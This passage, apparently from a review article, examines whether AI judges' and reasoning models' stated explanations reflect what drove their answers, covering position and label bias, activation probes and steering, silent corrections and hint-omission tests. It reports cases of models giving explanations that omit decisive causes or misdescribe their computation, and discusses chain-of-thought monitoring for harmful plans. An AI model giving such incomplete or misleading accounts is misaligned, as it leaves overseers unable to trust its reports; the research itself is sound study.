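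Even on ELI5, the two judges may not have mentioned the date when it changed their verdict. The acknowledgement rate covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change. Qwen3's figures imply that the labels changed at least 32% of its verdicts, but the 57% of its reasons that mention the date could all be for verdicts that stayed the same. The study doesn't report how often the judges mentioned a label on pairs where swapping it changed the verdict. This doesn't affect the result for judges with a rate of zero, because they never mentioned a label.

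Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the judgment either. On ELI5, the author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma 3's reasons and 46% of Qwen3's, yet their net shifts were 0 and −3 points, respectively. Gender labels were never mentioned in any judge's reasons, but this omission may be accurate because they had little effect on any judge.

The format of the reasons probably helps explain why they didn't mention labels. The prompt requested only a brief explanation and told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, so the judge had little encouragement to discuss anything else. It also listed the verdict before the reason, so a judge that followed this layout chose an answer before explaining it. Judges might mention labels more often if they reasoned at greater length before giving a verdict.

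These studies also tested labels, such as dates, and not order. The prompt states the date, so a judge can quote it and may even have good grounds to use it, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date. Order is never a good reason for a judgment, and the prompt doesn't state it. It seems likely that judges mention order even less than labels, but these experiments didn't measure that.

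### Reasons for equivalent summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels also change what a judge writes when its verdict stays the same. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers told the judge that a language model had written one and an older extraction program the other, then reversed these labels. They also tried using no labels, and using credible-looking badges that carried no information. In a final condition, they told the judge after its verdict that the labels had been the wrong way round.

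With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts after this last disclosure. They changed only 5–22% when they first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes. Part of the drop probably comes from ties. Without labels, judges using the ordinary prompt almost never called the equivalent summaries equal, while judges that wrote notes first did so 82–94% of the time.

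The evidence on the explanations themselves is weaker. To measure how much an explanation changed, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated

(1 − *c*) / 2,

where *c* is the similarity of the two lists, from −1 to 1. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 when the verdict was the same with and without labels. By this formula, *c* would be between −0.62 and −0.50, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same comparison. The values may instead come from another measure in the paper, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. In either case, small changes to a prompt often alter a model's wording, and the study doesn't report how much an irrelevant edit would have changed these explanations.

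A second measure is the share of explanations that are closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the opposite one. Scores were about 0.43 for Mistral 7B and 0.25–0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are below 0.5, so more explanations were closer to the opposite description, although Tapwal and colleagues treat the scores as signs of alignment with the favoured label.

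The pattern is clearer in a test where Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary. Under the ordinary prompt, 30–55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, for example by praising detail. Telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share to 48–70%, while having it write notes with quotations first lowered the share to 15–26%. A longer list of criteria may simply give a judge more ways to justify a preference. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and they randomised the order of the summaries without testing its effect.

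### Whether judges mention order

Chua and colleagues checked directly whether a judge's reasoning mentioned the order of the answers, though in very few cases. GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step about which of two answers was better, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 51% of 600 pairs. The researchers read 15 chains of reasoning in which order had affected the verdict, and none mentioned it. They also read 15 chains from each of two retrained versions of the model, and none of those mentioned order either.

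At 95% confidence, zero mentions in 15 chains is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, and zero in 45 is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The result therefore rules out frequent mentions by this model but not occasional ones. It also comes from a model several generations old.

The study mainly aimed to train this kind of bias away. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's reasoning on questions without a hint, then trained the model to give the same reasoning when the prompt contained one. This reduced the effect of hints by 86% on new kinds of question and reduced eight other biases by an average of 37%. But flips fell only from 51% to 49%, and ordinary additional training reduced them to 48%. Chua and colleagues point out that their method needs a prompt without the bias, which isn't possible here because one of the two answers always has to come first.

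### Judges that find the flaw in only one order

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence about what judges write when their verdicts depend on order. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs, each made up of a description of an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and a copy edited to contain one methodological flaw, such as tuning a method on its own test data. The median description has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of them. Judges see each pair in both orders and have to choose the sounder design.

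Claude Opus 5 chose the original design in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of its individual verdicts but in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. If *a* is the share of correct verdicts and *b* the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, it is right in exactly one order on

2(*a* − *b*)

of the pairs, or about 46% for Opus 4.6. When judges got only one order right, it was usually the one with the original design first. In those cases they chose the first-shown design both times.

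These flip rates are high partly because the researchers removed pairs that some models had already solved in both orders. The labels are also imperfect. Based on reviews by people with graduate training in machine learning, the researchers estimate that 86% of the planted flaws are real and serious enough to make the original clearly better. Label errors affect the accuracy figures but not the flip rates, which measure only whether a judge's verdict changes with the order.

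A judge that prefers whatever comes first would be right whenever the original came first, even without noticing the flaw. To check for this, Ebadian and colleagues took every case in which a judge was right in only one order and examined its reasoning in that order. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. For an exact match, the judge had to identify the altered part of the design, what was wrong with it and why that was a problem.

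The table shows the results for seven of the 19 judges. The shares of all pairs are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Pairs right in only one order | Share of all pairs | Reasoning that named the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 438 | 24% | 83.6% |
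| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 532 | 29% | 73.5% |

The 19 judges named the planted flaw in their reasoning in 85.5% of 8,781 cases. In another 14.4%, they criticised the altered part of the design for a different reason. In the remaining eight cases, they found no flaw. The choice of auditor seems to have mattered little. When two other models rechecked 80 of the exact matches, one agreed with 79 and the other with 73.

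Ebadian and colleagues conclude that these correct verdicts were usually not lucky guesses. The evidence supports this insofar as the judges could find the flaw and explain it. The most striking case is Opus 4.6, which flipped on nearly half of the pairs but gave the right reason for 92% of its correct verdicts on them.

The audit doesn't show that finding the flaw decided the verdict. A judge might settle on the first design and then look for something wrong with the second. It would probably find the planted flaw, because the two texts are otherwise almost identical. To test for this, researchers could tell a judge to defend the original design and count how often it names the flaw. If the rate was also around 90%, the audit would be weak evidence of how the judge reached its verdict.

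The audit checked the judges' written reasons only for mention of the planted flaw, and only in the order where the judge was right. It did not check whether the reasons mentioned order.

### How a true reason can leave out the effect of order

Suppose a judge prefers design A when A comes first, and explains that B tunes its method on the test data. This is true and a good reason to prefer A. But when the order is reversed, the judge prefers B, even though B still tunes on the test data. Because this flaw is present in both orders, it can't by itself explain why the verdict differs between them.

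We can make this more precise with the earlier model of position bias, where *θ* stands for quality and *β* for the pull towards the first position. If the flaw in B gives a *θ* of 0.5 and the judge has a *β* of 0.8, the chances of picking A are as follows.

| | A first | A second |
|---|---|---|
| B has the flaw | 93% | 35% |
| B has no flaw | 83% | 17% |

The flaw makes A more likely to win in either order, so the judge's reason is relevant as well as true. The difference between 93% and 35% comes from *β*, which the reason doesn't mention. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation, and one of them, completeness, requires it to include every important cause. By that standard, the judge's reason is unfaithful, though true.

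Order could also affect the verdict by changing what the judge notices. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation for the effect, but they suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how the judge then sees the original. A judge that read the original first might treat it as the standard and notice the change in the second design, but the change might look normal if the judge read the flawed design first. In that case, the judge's reason would be a fair account of the verdict in one order, but it would omit that the judge noticed the flaw only because of the order.

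Some of the printed reasons fit the first explanation better. In one pair, the flawed design leaves failed cases out when calculating a win rate. When the original came first, the judge wrote that this "raises a red flag", but when the original came second, the judge praised the exclusion for isolating the effect under study. The judge noticed the altered step both times but evaluated it in opposite ways. Ebadian and colleagues found other cases in which a judge identified the problem and still chose the flawed design, for example because the problem was disclosed or the design followed common practice. They selected these examples to illustrate types of failure, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

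Order also affected reasoning length and reported confidence when the verdict did not change, which a count of flips misses. On pairs that a judge got right in both orders, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported lower confidence when the original came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the models that showed it wrote longer reasoning in that order even on pairs where they reported the same confidence in both orders.

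As with the reversed questions, a reader who sees only one of the judge's explanations is unlikely to notice the problem. Comparing the explanations from both orders can reveal it, most clearly when the judge treats the same feature as a fault in one order and a strength in the other. This requires a second run of the judge, which would already reveal the flip, but the explanations can also help show whether the judge missed something in one order or saw it both times and weighed it differently.

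Scoring each design separately removes the order effect, but on 1,000 of the pairs it made every judge less accurate than comparing the two designs did, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest order effect, had the smallest drop. The best judge, Opus 5, gave the original the higher score on only 68.8% of the pairs, with ties counted as half, where guessing would give 50%.

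## Measurements inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in each layer. Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations while it judges or solves a problem, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that such measurements might support. The first is that the activations contain a piece of information, because a classifier can predict it from them. The second is that the activations influence the output, because editing them changes it. The third is that the model relied on that information when it produced its output without any edits. Their experiments on judges support the first two claims, and the paper doesn't make the third.

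### How order enters a model

In each layer, attention updates a token's activations with a weighted average of activations across tokens. In most language models, causal masking limits this average to the token itself and earlier ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect of stacking many such layers.

Let *P*ₜ(*i*, *j*) be the share of token *i*'s content that comes from input token *j* after *t* + 1 layers of attention. If nothing else tells the model about position, then for every token *i*

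*P*ₜ(*i*, 1) → 1 as *t* → ∞.

The first token can draw only on itself, while every other token takes some of its content from earlier ones, so with each layer a larger share of the content comes from the start of the text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The table shows where the third token's content comes from.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
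|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Position encodings, which give the model information about distance, usually pull the other way. In the simplest kind, attention to a token *x* places back shrinks by a factor of e^(−*mx*), where *m* sets the strength of the decay. The number of routes through the layers grows with distance, however. Up to constant factors, the combined influence of a token *x* places back is

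C(*t* + *x*, *x*) · e^(−*mx*),

where C(*t* + *x*, *x*) counts the routes. This is largest at about

*x*\* = *t* / (e^*m* − 1).

Suppose a judge has just read two answers of 300 tokens each, and *m* is 0.05. With *t* = 10, the peak is 195 tokens back, in the second answer. With *t* = 30, it is 585 tokens back, in the first answer. Depth therefore moves the peak toward earlier text, while distance decay moves it toward recent text. The constant factors depend on the content, so the real peak may be elsewhere. Many current models use rotary encodings, which have a gentler decay but the same trade-off.

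Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks made of attention layers and a classifier. The networks read eight labelled items and had to find the label of the one that matched a query. Even when the training data favoured no position, deeper networks did better when the match came early. Networks did worst on matches in the middle only when their training data had favoured both ends. Large models are also known to have this weakness in the middle.

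### The objection from real models

Large models don't in fact draw nearly everything from the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by the residual connection, which the theorem leaves out. A real layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing activations instead of replacing them. They represent one layer as

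*R* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λA*,

where *A* holds the attention weights, *I* leaves every token as it was, and *λ* is the weight of attention in that layer.

With *λ* = 0.1 in the three-token example, the third token's content after ten layers is about 30% from the first token, 19% from the second and 50% from itself. The first and last tokens now have more influence than the middle one. In an infinitely deep model, all content would still come from the first token if *λ* stayed at 0.1. Preventing this requires *λ* to shrink across layers fast enough for the sum of its values to be finite. The models in the study have 28 to 80 layers, so the relevant measure for them is how far content shifts toward the first token within that depth.

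Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated *λ* for each layer of ten models and predicted how much each token would influence the next word. They compared these predictions with the measured effect of small changes to each token. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the text's length to match the measurements, compared with 62% for the theory without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six of the models, the influence of early and late text changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

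### How much of a verdict this explains

The theories describe how much each part of a text influences the output, but not whether that influence helps or hurts an answer. If a judge draws more on the second answer, its verdict might reflect more of that answer's strengths or more of its faults. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave for later work even the question of how influence relates to finding information in a long text.

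Architecture alone can't explain the direction of a judge's bias either. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the last answer in preference pairs but not on factual questions, even though its layers and encoding were the same for both. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of the bias also varies greatly between models, even on the same pairs of summaries. Training presumably accounts for much of this, as it did in the small networks.

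The theory does cover the mask and the position encoding, the two routes for order that PINE closes.

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 open judge models as the models ran, and found pathways that carry position bias, which they could switch off. Replacing activations 58% of the way through the layers (at the median) was enough to change a verdict, but the verdict could be read from the activations only at about 91%.

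They also found that a judge's activations can identify the better answer more accurately than its verdict does. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, it reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe's advantage was much smaller on most other benchmarks, and on JudgeBench it did no better than averaging over the judge's two orders.

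### Predicting a flip from one order

Finding a flip normally takes two runs of the judge. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested whether activations from the first run could predict one. Four small open judges compared 534 pairs from JudgeBench, each writing brief reasoning, a confidence score and a verdict. The researchers recorded each judge's activations just before the verdict and trained a probe on them to predict whether the verdict would flip.

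The probe's performance is measured by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen flipping pair a higher score than a randomly chosen stable pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison in the table combines simpler predictors from the same run: the judge's stated confidence, the relative probabilities of the two verdicts, the difference in the answers' lengths, and which answer the judge chose.

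| Judge | Flip rate | Probe | Simpler predictors combined | Same probe method on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The probe beats the simpler predictors by 0.062 to 0.113. For MT-Bench, the researchers used probes trained only on JudgeBench, so the signal isn't tied to one set of questions. Chance variation is unlikely to explain the flips, since rerunning the identical prompt changed none of 100 verdicts for any judge, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

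The probes' predictions partly reflect which answer the judge chose. If a judge favours the first position but chose the second answer, quality probably outweighed that bias, and the verdict is unlikely to flip. When Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs with the same choice, the AUROC for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.850 to 0.785, but all four probes still beat the simpler predictors, by 0.108 to 0.126. The probes may be detecting that the two answers are close in quality. Stated confidence and verdict probabilities should also reveal this, but both may be less informative after a judge has argued for one side.

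In the original order, the verdicts matched the reference labels on 60–69% of stable pairs and 47–51% of flipping pairs. The range for flipping pairs is not very informative about the judges, because the two orders give opposite verdicts on each pair. Exactly one verdict is right, so accuracy averaged over both orders has to be 50%. On stable pairs, 31–40% of the verdicts were wrong, and a probe that perfectly predicted flips would leave these errors in place.

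The method could save computation if a developer judged pairs in the second order only when their predicted risk was high, but Shaik and colleagues didn't test this. The method requires the judge's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide, and enough pairs judged in both orders to train the probe.

### The critique vector

The main question about silent correction is whether a model that writes 3 + 4 = 6 but still answers correctly has detected the error. Phan and colleagues looked for signs of detection in the activations of their four reasoning models.

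They used 1,000 training questions from GSM8K and compared two runs on each. One had a correct chain and a correct answer. The other had an inserted error, a wrong chain and a correct answer. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the final answer and took the mean difference between the runs:

*v* = average over questions of (*h* with the error − *h* without it),

where *h* is the averaged activations at a chosen layer. They call *v* the critique vector. To see which words it favours, they passed it through the step that normally turns activations into word probabilities. For the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, the top words included "Wait", "however" and Chinese expressions for "but actually". For Qwen3-4B they included "wrongly" and "Nope".

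A probe trained on the two kinds of run separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both GSM8K and MATH500. However, only one kind has a corrupted chain and an answer that contradicts it, so the probe could be detecting either of those differences rather than a correction.

Phan and colleagues tested whether the probe merely detects corrupted reasoning by applying it to runs with an inserted error in which the answer stayed wrong. It classed 64–68% of these as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that did recover. They describe the lower figure as close to the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the probe doesn't merely detect corruption. But that figure should be compared with the rate for sound chains, which the probe should almost never class as recovered, given how well it separates them from recovered runs. The probe therefore responds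 to corruption as well as to recovery.

The researchers' second test gives stronger evidence. They trained a new probe to distinguish recovered from unrecovered runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86–0.96 on MATH500. Because all of these runs had inserted errors, corruption alone can't explain the result. But the activations again come from the final answer, where a recovered run has 3 + 4 = 7 and an unrecovered one may repeat the 6 from the chain. The probe might be detecting that the answer differs from the chain, which a reader can also see. To show that a model detected the error while writing the chain, the researchers would need to measure activations in the chain itself.

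### Steering with the critique vector

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Phan and colleagues replaced the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the critique direction. A positive *α* strengthens that direction and a negative *α* weakens it. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with *α* = 1 and fell to just above 50% with *α* = −1. The other models showed the same pattern.

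Steering also affected how well the models found errors in other people's solutions. Positive steering raised overall accuracy on ProcessBench by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and negative steering lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect, so adding a word associated with mistakes does not by itself explain the result.

The vector clearly influences how a model treats errors. It may do this by making the model more inclined to object and recheck in general, which would fit the words it promotes. In some tests, positive steering made Qwen3-4B more likely to reject correct solutions. Phan and colleagues also measure only whether the final answer is right, so some of the gain may come from explicit corrections in the chain. The experiment doesn't establish that unsteered models rely on this direction when they correct errors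 silently.

On problems without inserted errors, the gains were small. MATH500 accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. The GSM8K results are hard to interpret because the paper gives Qwen3-4B's unsteered accuracy as 57.7% in these results but 96% in an earlier table.

### A signal that predicts wrong answers

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors that models made on their own. Using 100 MATH-500 problems, they trained a probe to predict whether a chain of thought had reached a wrong answer, based on the activations at the end of the chain. On 200 other problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5 3B. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the same model gave an average of 4.55 for its wrong chains and 4.87 for its right ones.

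The 0.95 is one of the best results. In cross-validation on the training problems, AUROC for the nine models ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. The five models tested on separate problems scored between 0.72 and 0.96.

Yuan and colleagues' probe could predict a wrong answer from the first step, with an AUROC of 0.79, before any error had appeared in the text. They conclude that models internally detect their errors and conceal them, but there may be no error to detect that early. A simpler reading is that the probe partly detects hard problems.

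To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. Wrong chains scored 0.55 standard deviations higher for Qwen2.5 3B, but only 0.13 higher for the 14-billion-parameter version. For a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, right chains scored higher, but this could be chance because the comparison covered only 14 problems. The probe therefore detects something about the individual chain in some models, but less than one would infer from the 0.95 figure.

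The evidence for concealment is also weak. A classifier based only on word frequencies in the first step had an AUROC of 0.59, but it couldn't check arithmetic. In the paper's own example of a hidden error, the model calculates a week's milk by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7, which any attentive reader would notice.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers with the signal, using Qwen2.5 3B and 7B:

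1. They steered the models away from the error direction. The best gains were 3 points for the 3B model and 4 for the 7B model, while the strongest steering cost the 3B model 6 points.
2. They generated 12 chains per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% and 70% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote in both models.
3. They considered using the probe to trigger a second attempt. Always asking for a revision lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong raised it by only 1.
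4. They copied activations from a right chain into a new run on the same problem, a technique called patching. An equal blend of the old and new activations reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

The second result supports the idea that the probe mostly detects difficulty. All 12 chains answer the same problem, so a score that reflects difficulty can't help choose among them.

The researchers conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The patching experiment is poor evidence for this, because an edit that makes the output incoherent can't show what a working signal would have done. In one exception, subtracting the error direction in the patching test raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages would fit a test of 15 problems, in which case the model went from five right answers to seven.

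### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured and edited different things. One finds a direction that improves error correction, while the other finds that its error signal can't be used to correct errors.

| | Phan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Inserted into the chain | The model's own |
| Runs compared | Right answers after wrong and after sound chains | Wrong and right answers |
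| Main point of measurement | Across the final answer | End of the chain |
| Models | Four reasoning models | Eight ordinary models and one reasoning model |
| Steering | Adds the critique direction | Removes the error direction |

Steering a model to recheck its work can help if the model can solve the problem, as most models given inserted errors could. Removing a sign of failure gives the model no new way to solve a problem that is hard for it, and might even remove a useful warning. The two studies are most comparable on problems without inserted errors, where both report mostly small gains from steering. Their results are compatible, and a direct test would add the critique vector to the same models' own wrong chains.

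### Right answers from the activations of wrong chains

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, asked whether a wrong chain of thought still carries the information needed for the right answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step. They then prompted each model to answer the same question directly, and replaced the activations of the prompt's last token at one layer with those of a single token from the chain.

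Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain and 8.7% without one. With patching, at least one replacement led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. These totals include the problems that the models had already solved. Llama's original chain was wrong on about 203 problems, and patching recovered the right answer on all but six of them, or about 97%.

This result is weaker than it sounds because only one replacement had to work, and a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 attempts in Llama. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still produced the right answer. With so many attempts, disturbing the activations could by itself account for some recoveries.

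The patch may also just prompt the model to reason step by step. The question is still in the prompt, and the model can write up to 400 tokens after the patch. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full chain and 10.8% when it gave only an answer. Tokens from the first quarter of the original chain worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. With enough room to write, patching a single early position and layer recovered up to 80% of the answers, close to Llama's normal accuracy with a chain.

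The experiment shows that a model with a wrong chain can often still solve the problem, but not that the wrong chain's activations already contained the solution. This fits the explanation that, in silent correction, models solve the problem again when they write the answer.

### Mental addition and the method a model describes

Researchers can sometimes trace a model's calculation in enough detail to compare it with the model's own explanation of it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of the model, traced which internal features contributed to an output, and checked parts of the result by editing those features in the original model.

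When the model added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, it used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. The model gave its account after the answer, so the account doesn't show that models misreport calculations they write out in a chain of reasoning. The researchers also say that the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

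In this case, though, tracing revealed a mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation that reading the text could not have revealed. Carrying the 1 is correct arithmetic and gives 95, so the explanation would pass the replay test.

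## Arguments over what a stated chain can be trusted for

People read a model's chain of reasoning to check that its answer is justified, to learn how the model reached it, or to watch for harmful plans. A silent correction undermines each of these uses in a different way.

Someone checking an answer needs a valid argument, regardless of what happened inside the model. A valid proof stays valid even if the model recalled the result and wrote the steps afterwards. A silent correction makes the argument invalid, as when a chain gives a triangle's sides as 5, 12 and 16 but its perimeter as 30. The reader can still find the error in the text and often fix it. In this case, replacing 16 with 13 makes the derivation sound.

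Correcting the chain doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the model got its answer of 13, because the corrected derivation is the reader's own.

A wrong number in a chain matters little to someone monitoring it for harmful plans. A stated intention to delete a user's files is visible even if the arithmetic is wrong. Silent correction of the number matters more, because it suggests that the model can get a result without writing down how. The risk depends on how much reasoning a model can do that way.

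### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain alone isn't enough to explain an answer. They ask for the factors that mattered and how those factors led to the answer, not for every computation. The table applies their four conditions to the triangle chain.

| Condition | Requirement | Chain with a hypotenuse of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would affect the answer | Fails, because the 16 had no effect on the 30 |
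| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the reasoning | May hold |
| Completeness | The chain discloses every critical cause | Fails, because the source of the 13 is missing |
| Soundness | The steps follow the standards of good reasoning | Fails, because the square root of 169 isn't 16 |

Barez and colleagues include soundness among four conditions they call jointly necessary, but they also say it isn't strictly required, since a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Silent corrections fail the completeness condition whether or not soundness is required.

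They still rate such chains "partially useful", because the answer is right and a reader can spot the inconsistency without access to the model. They rate a chain that argues for an answer planted in the prompt as "actively misleading", because it describes a decision process the model didn't use.

The milder rating makes sense only if the reader knows the answer is right. Someone who sees 16 followed by 30, and has no answer key, can tell that the two are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

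### The survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from the public archive arXiv to find out how often researchers rely on chains as explanations. They took the most recent ones that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025.

GPT-4o classified each paper using up to 12,000 characters of excerpts, including the abstract, the conclusion and the text around words such as "interpretability". Papers without any such words automatically went into the lowest level.

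| How the paper treats chains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No claim about interpretability, or a passing one | 63.1% |
| Shows chains to people as explanations, but builds nothing on them | 15.2% |
| Has a method that relies on chains to reflect the model's computation | 18.6% |
| Relies on chains for safety or deployment | 3.1% |

The paper's main figure of 21.7% combines the last two rows. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and vehicles, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. It did not decline over the period.

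The human check gives reason to doubt the 21.7%. An annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80. That standard is lenient, because labels one level apart count as agreement even when they fall on opposite sides of the line that defines the 21.7%. GPT-4o placed ten papers above that line that the annotator placed below it. If the sample resembles the full set, GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 above the line, so the annotator disagreed with nearly half of those placements.

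The paper's false-positive rate of 14.3% sounds less serious, but it appears to be a share of the papers the annotator put in the lowest levels, not of those GPT-4o flagged. The true share of papers that rely on chains could be nearer 12% than 22%, plus any GPT-4o missed, a number the paper doesn't report.

Most of the disputed papers used chains inside a method, for example as a reward signal, without claiming that the chains explain the model. GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding or verifying individual steps as an example of reliance on faithful chains. But a method that rewards correct steps needs a way to tell whether the steps are correct, and it can work even if the model didn't use those steps to find its answer.

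The earlier version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), also reported different figures, with 24.4% overall and 63% for autonomous systems, compared with 38% for autonomous systems in the later version. But even at 12%, about one paper in eight would have a central claim that fails if its chains are unfaithful.

### Does leaving out a cause make a chain unfaithful?

Much of the evidence against trusting stated chains comes from tests that add a hint to the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. Barez and colleagues cite one test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

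Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain unfaithful. The chain may just be incomplete, because a model's computation is spread across many parts of a network and a few sentences can't describe all of it.

Researchers gave three small models questions with a hint towards a wrong or different answer. The hint was a professor's opinion, an entry in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint. To test whether these chains had affected the answers, the researchers replaced each whole chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

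They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the chain. Let *x* and *c* be the original prompt and chain, *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ the prompt with the hint and the chain it produced, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

Suppose *p* is 0.2 with the original prompt and chain, 0.5 when only the prompt changes, and 0.6 when only the chain changes. Then the direct effect is 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.4. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the chains never mentioned the hint.

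This is good evidence that the chains influenced the answers rather than being added after the decision, but it doesn't show that they included the reason the model chose its answer. If a model argues for option C only because a professor suggested C, its chain can affect the answer and still omit the professor's suggestion. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, such a chain satisfies causal dependence but not completeness. The two sides therefore disagree less about the experiments than about whether an explanation that omits a decisive cause should be called faithful.

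Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that the model had merely left the hint out of the other chains. But the chance rises with *k* whenever mentions are possible. A model that mentions the hint in a random 10% of its chains would reach 81% with 16 chains, but a user normally reads only one. For the metadata and black-squares hints, the small models' curves stayed almost flat, as they also would if mentions were very rare.

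The study's measurement of mentions of the hint is also unreliable, because the model that detected them had 36% precision and 31% recall. The researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the tests of influence on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

Their defence, that a short account may omit things, covers only part of a silent correction. It justifies leaving out the source of the 13, but not stating a false value, the 16, and never retracting it.

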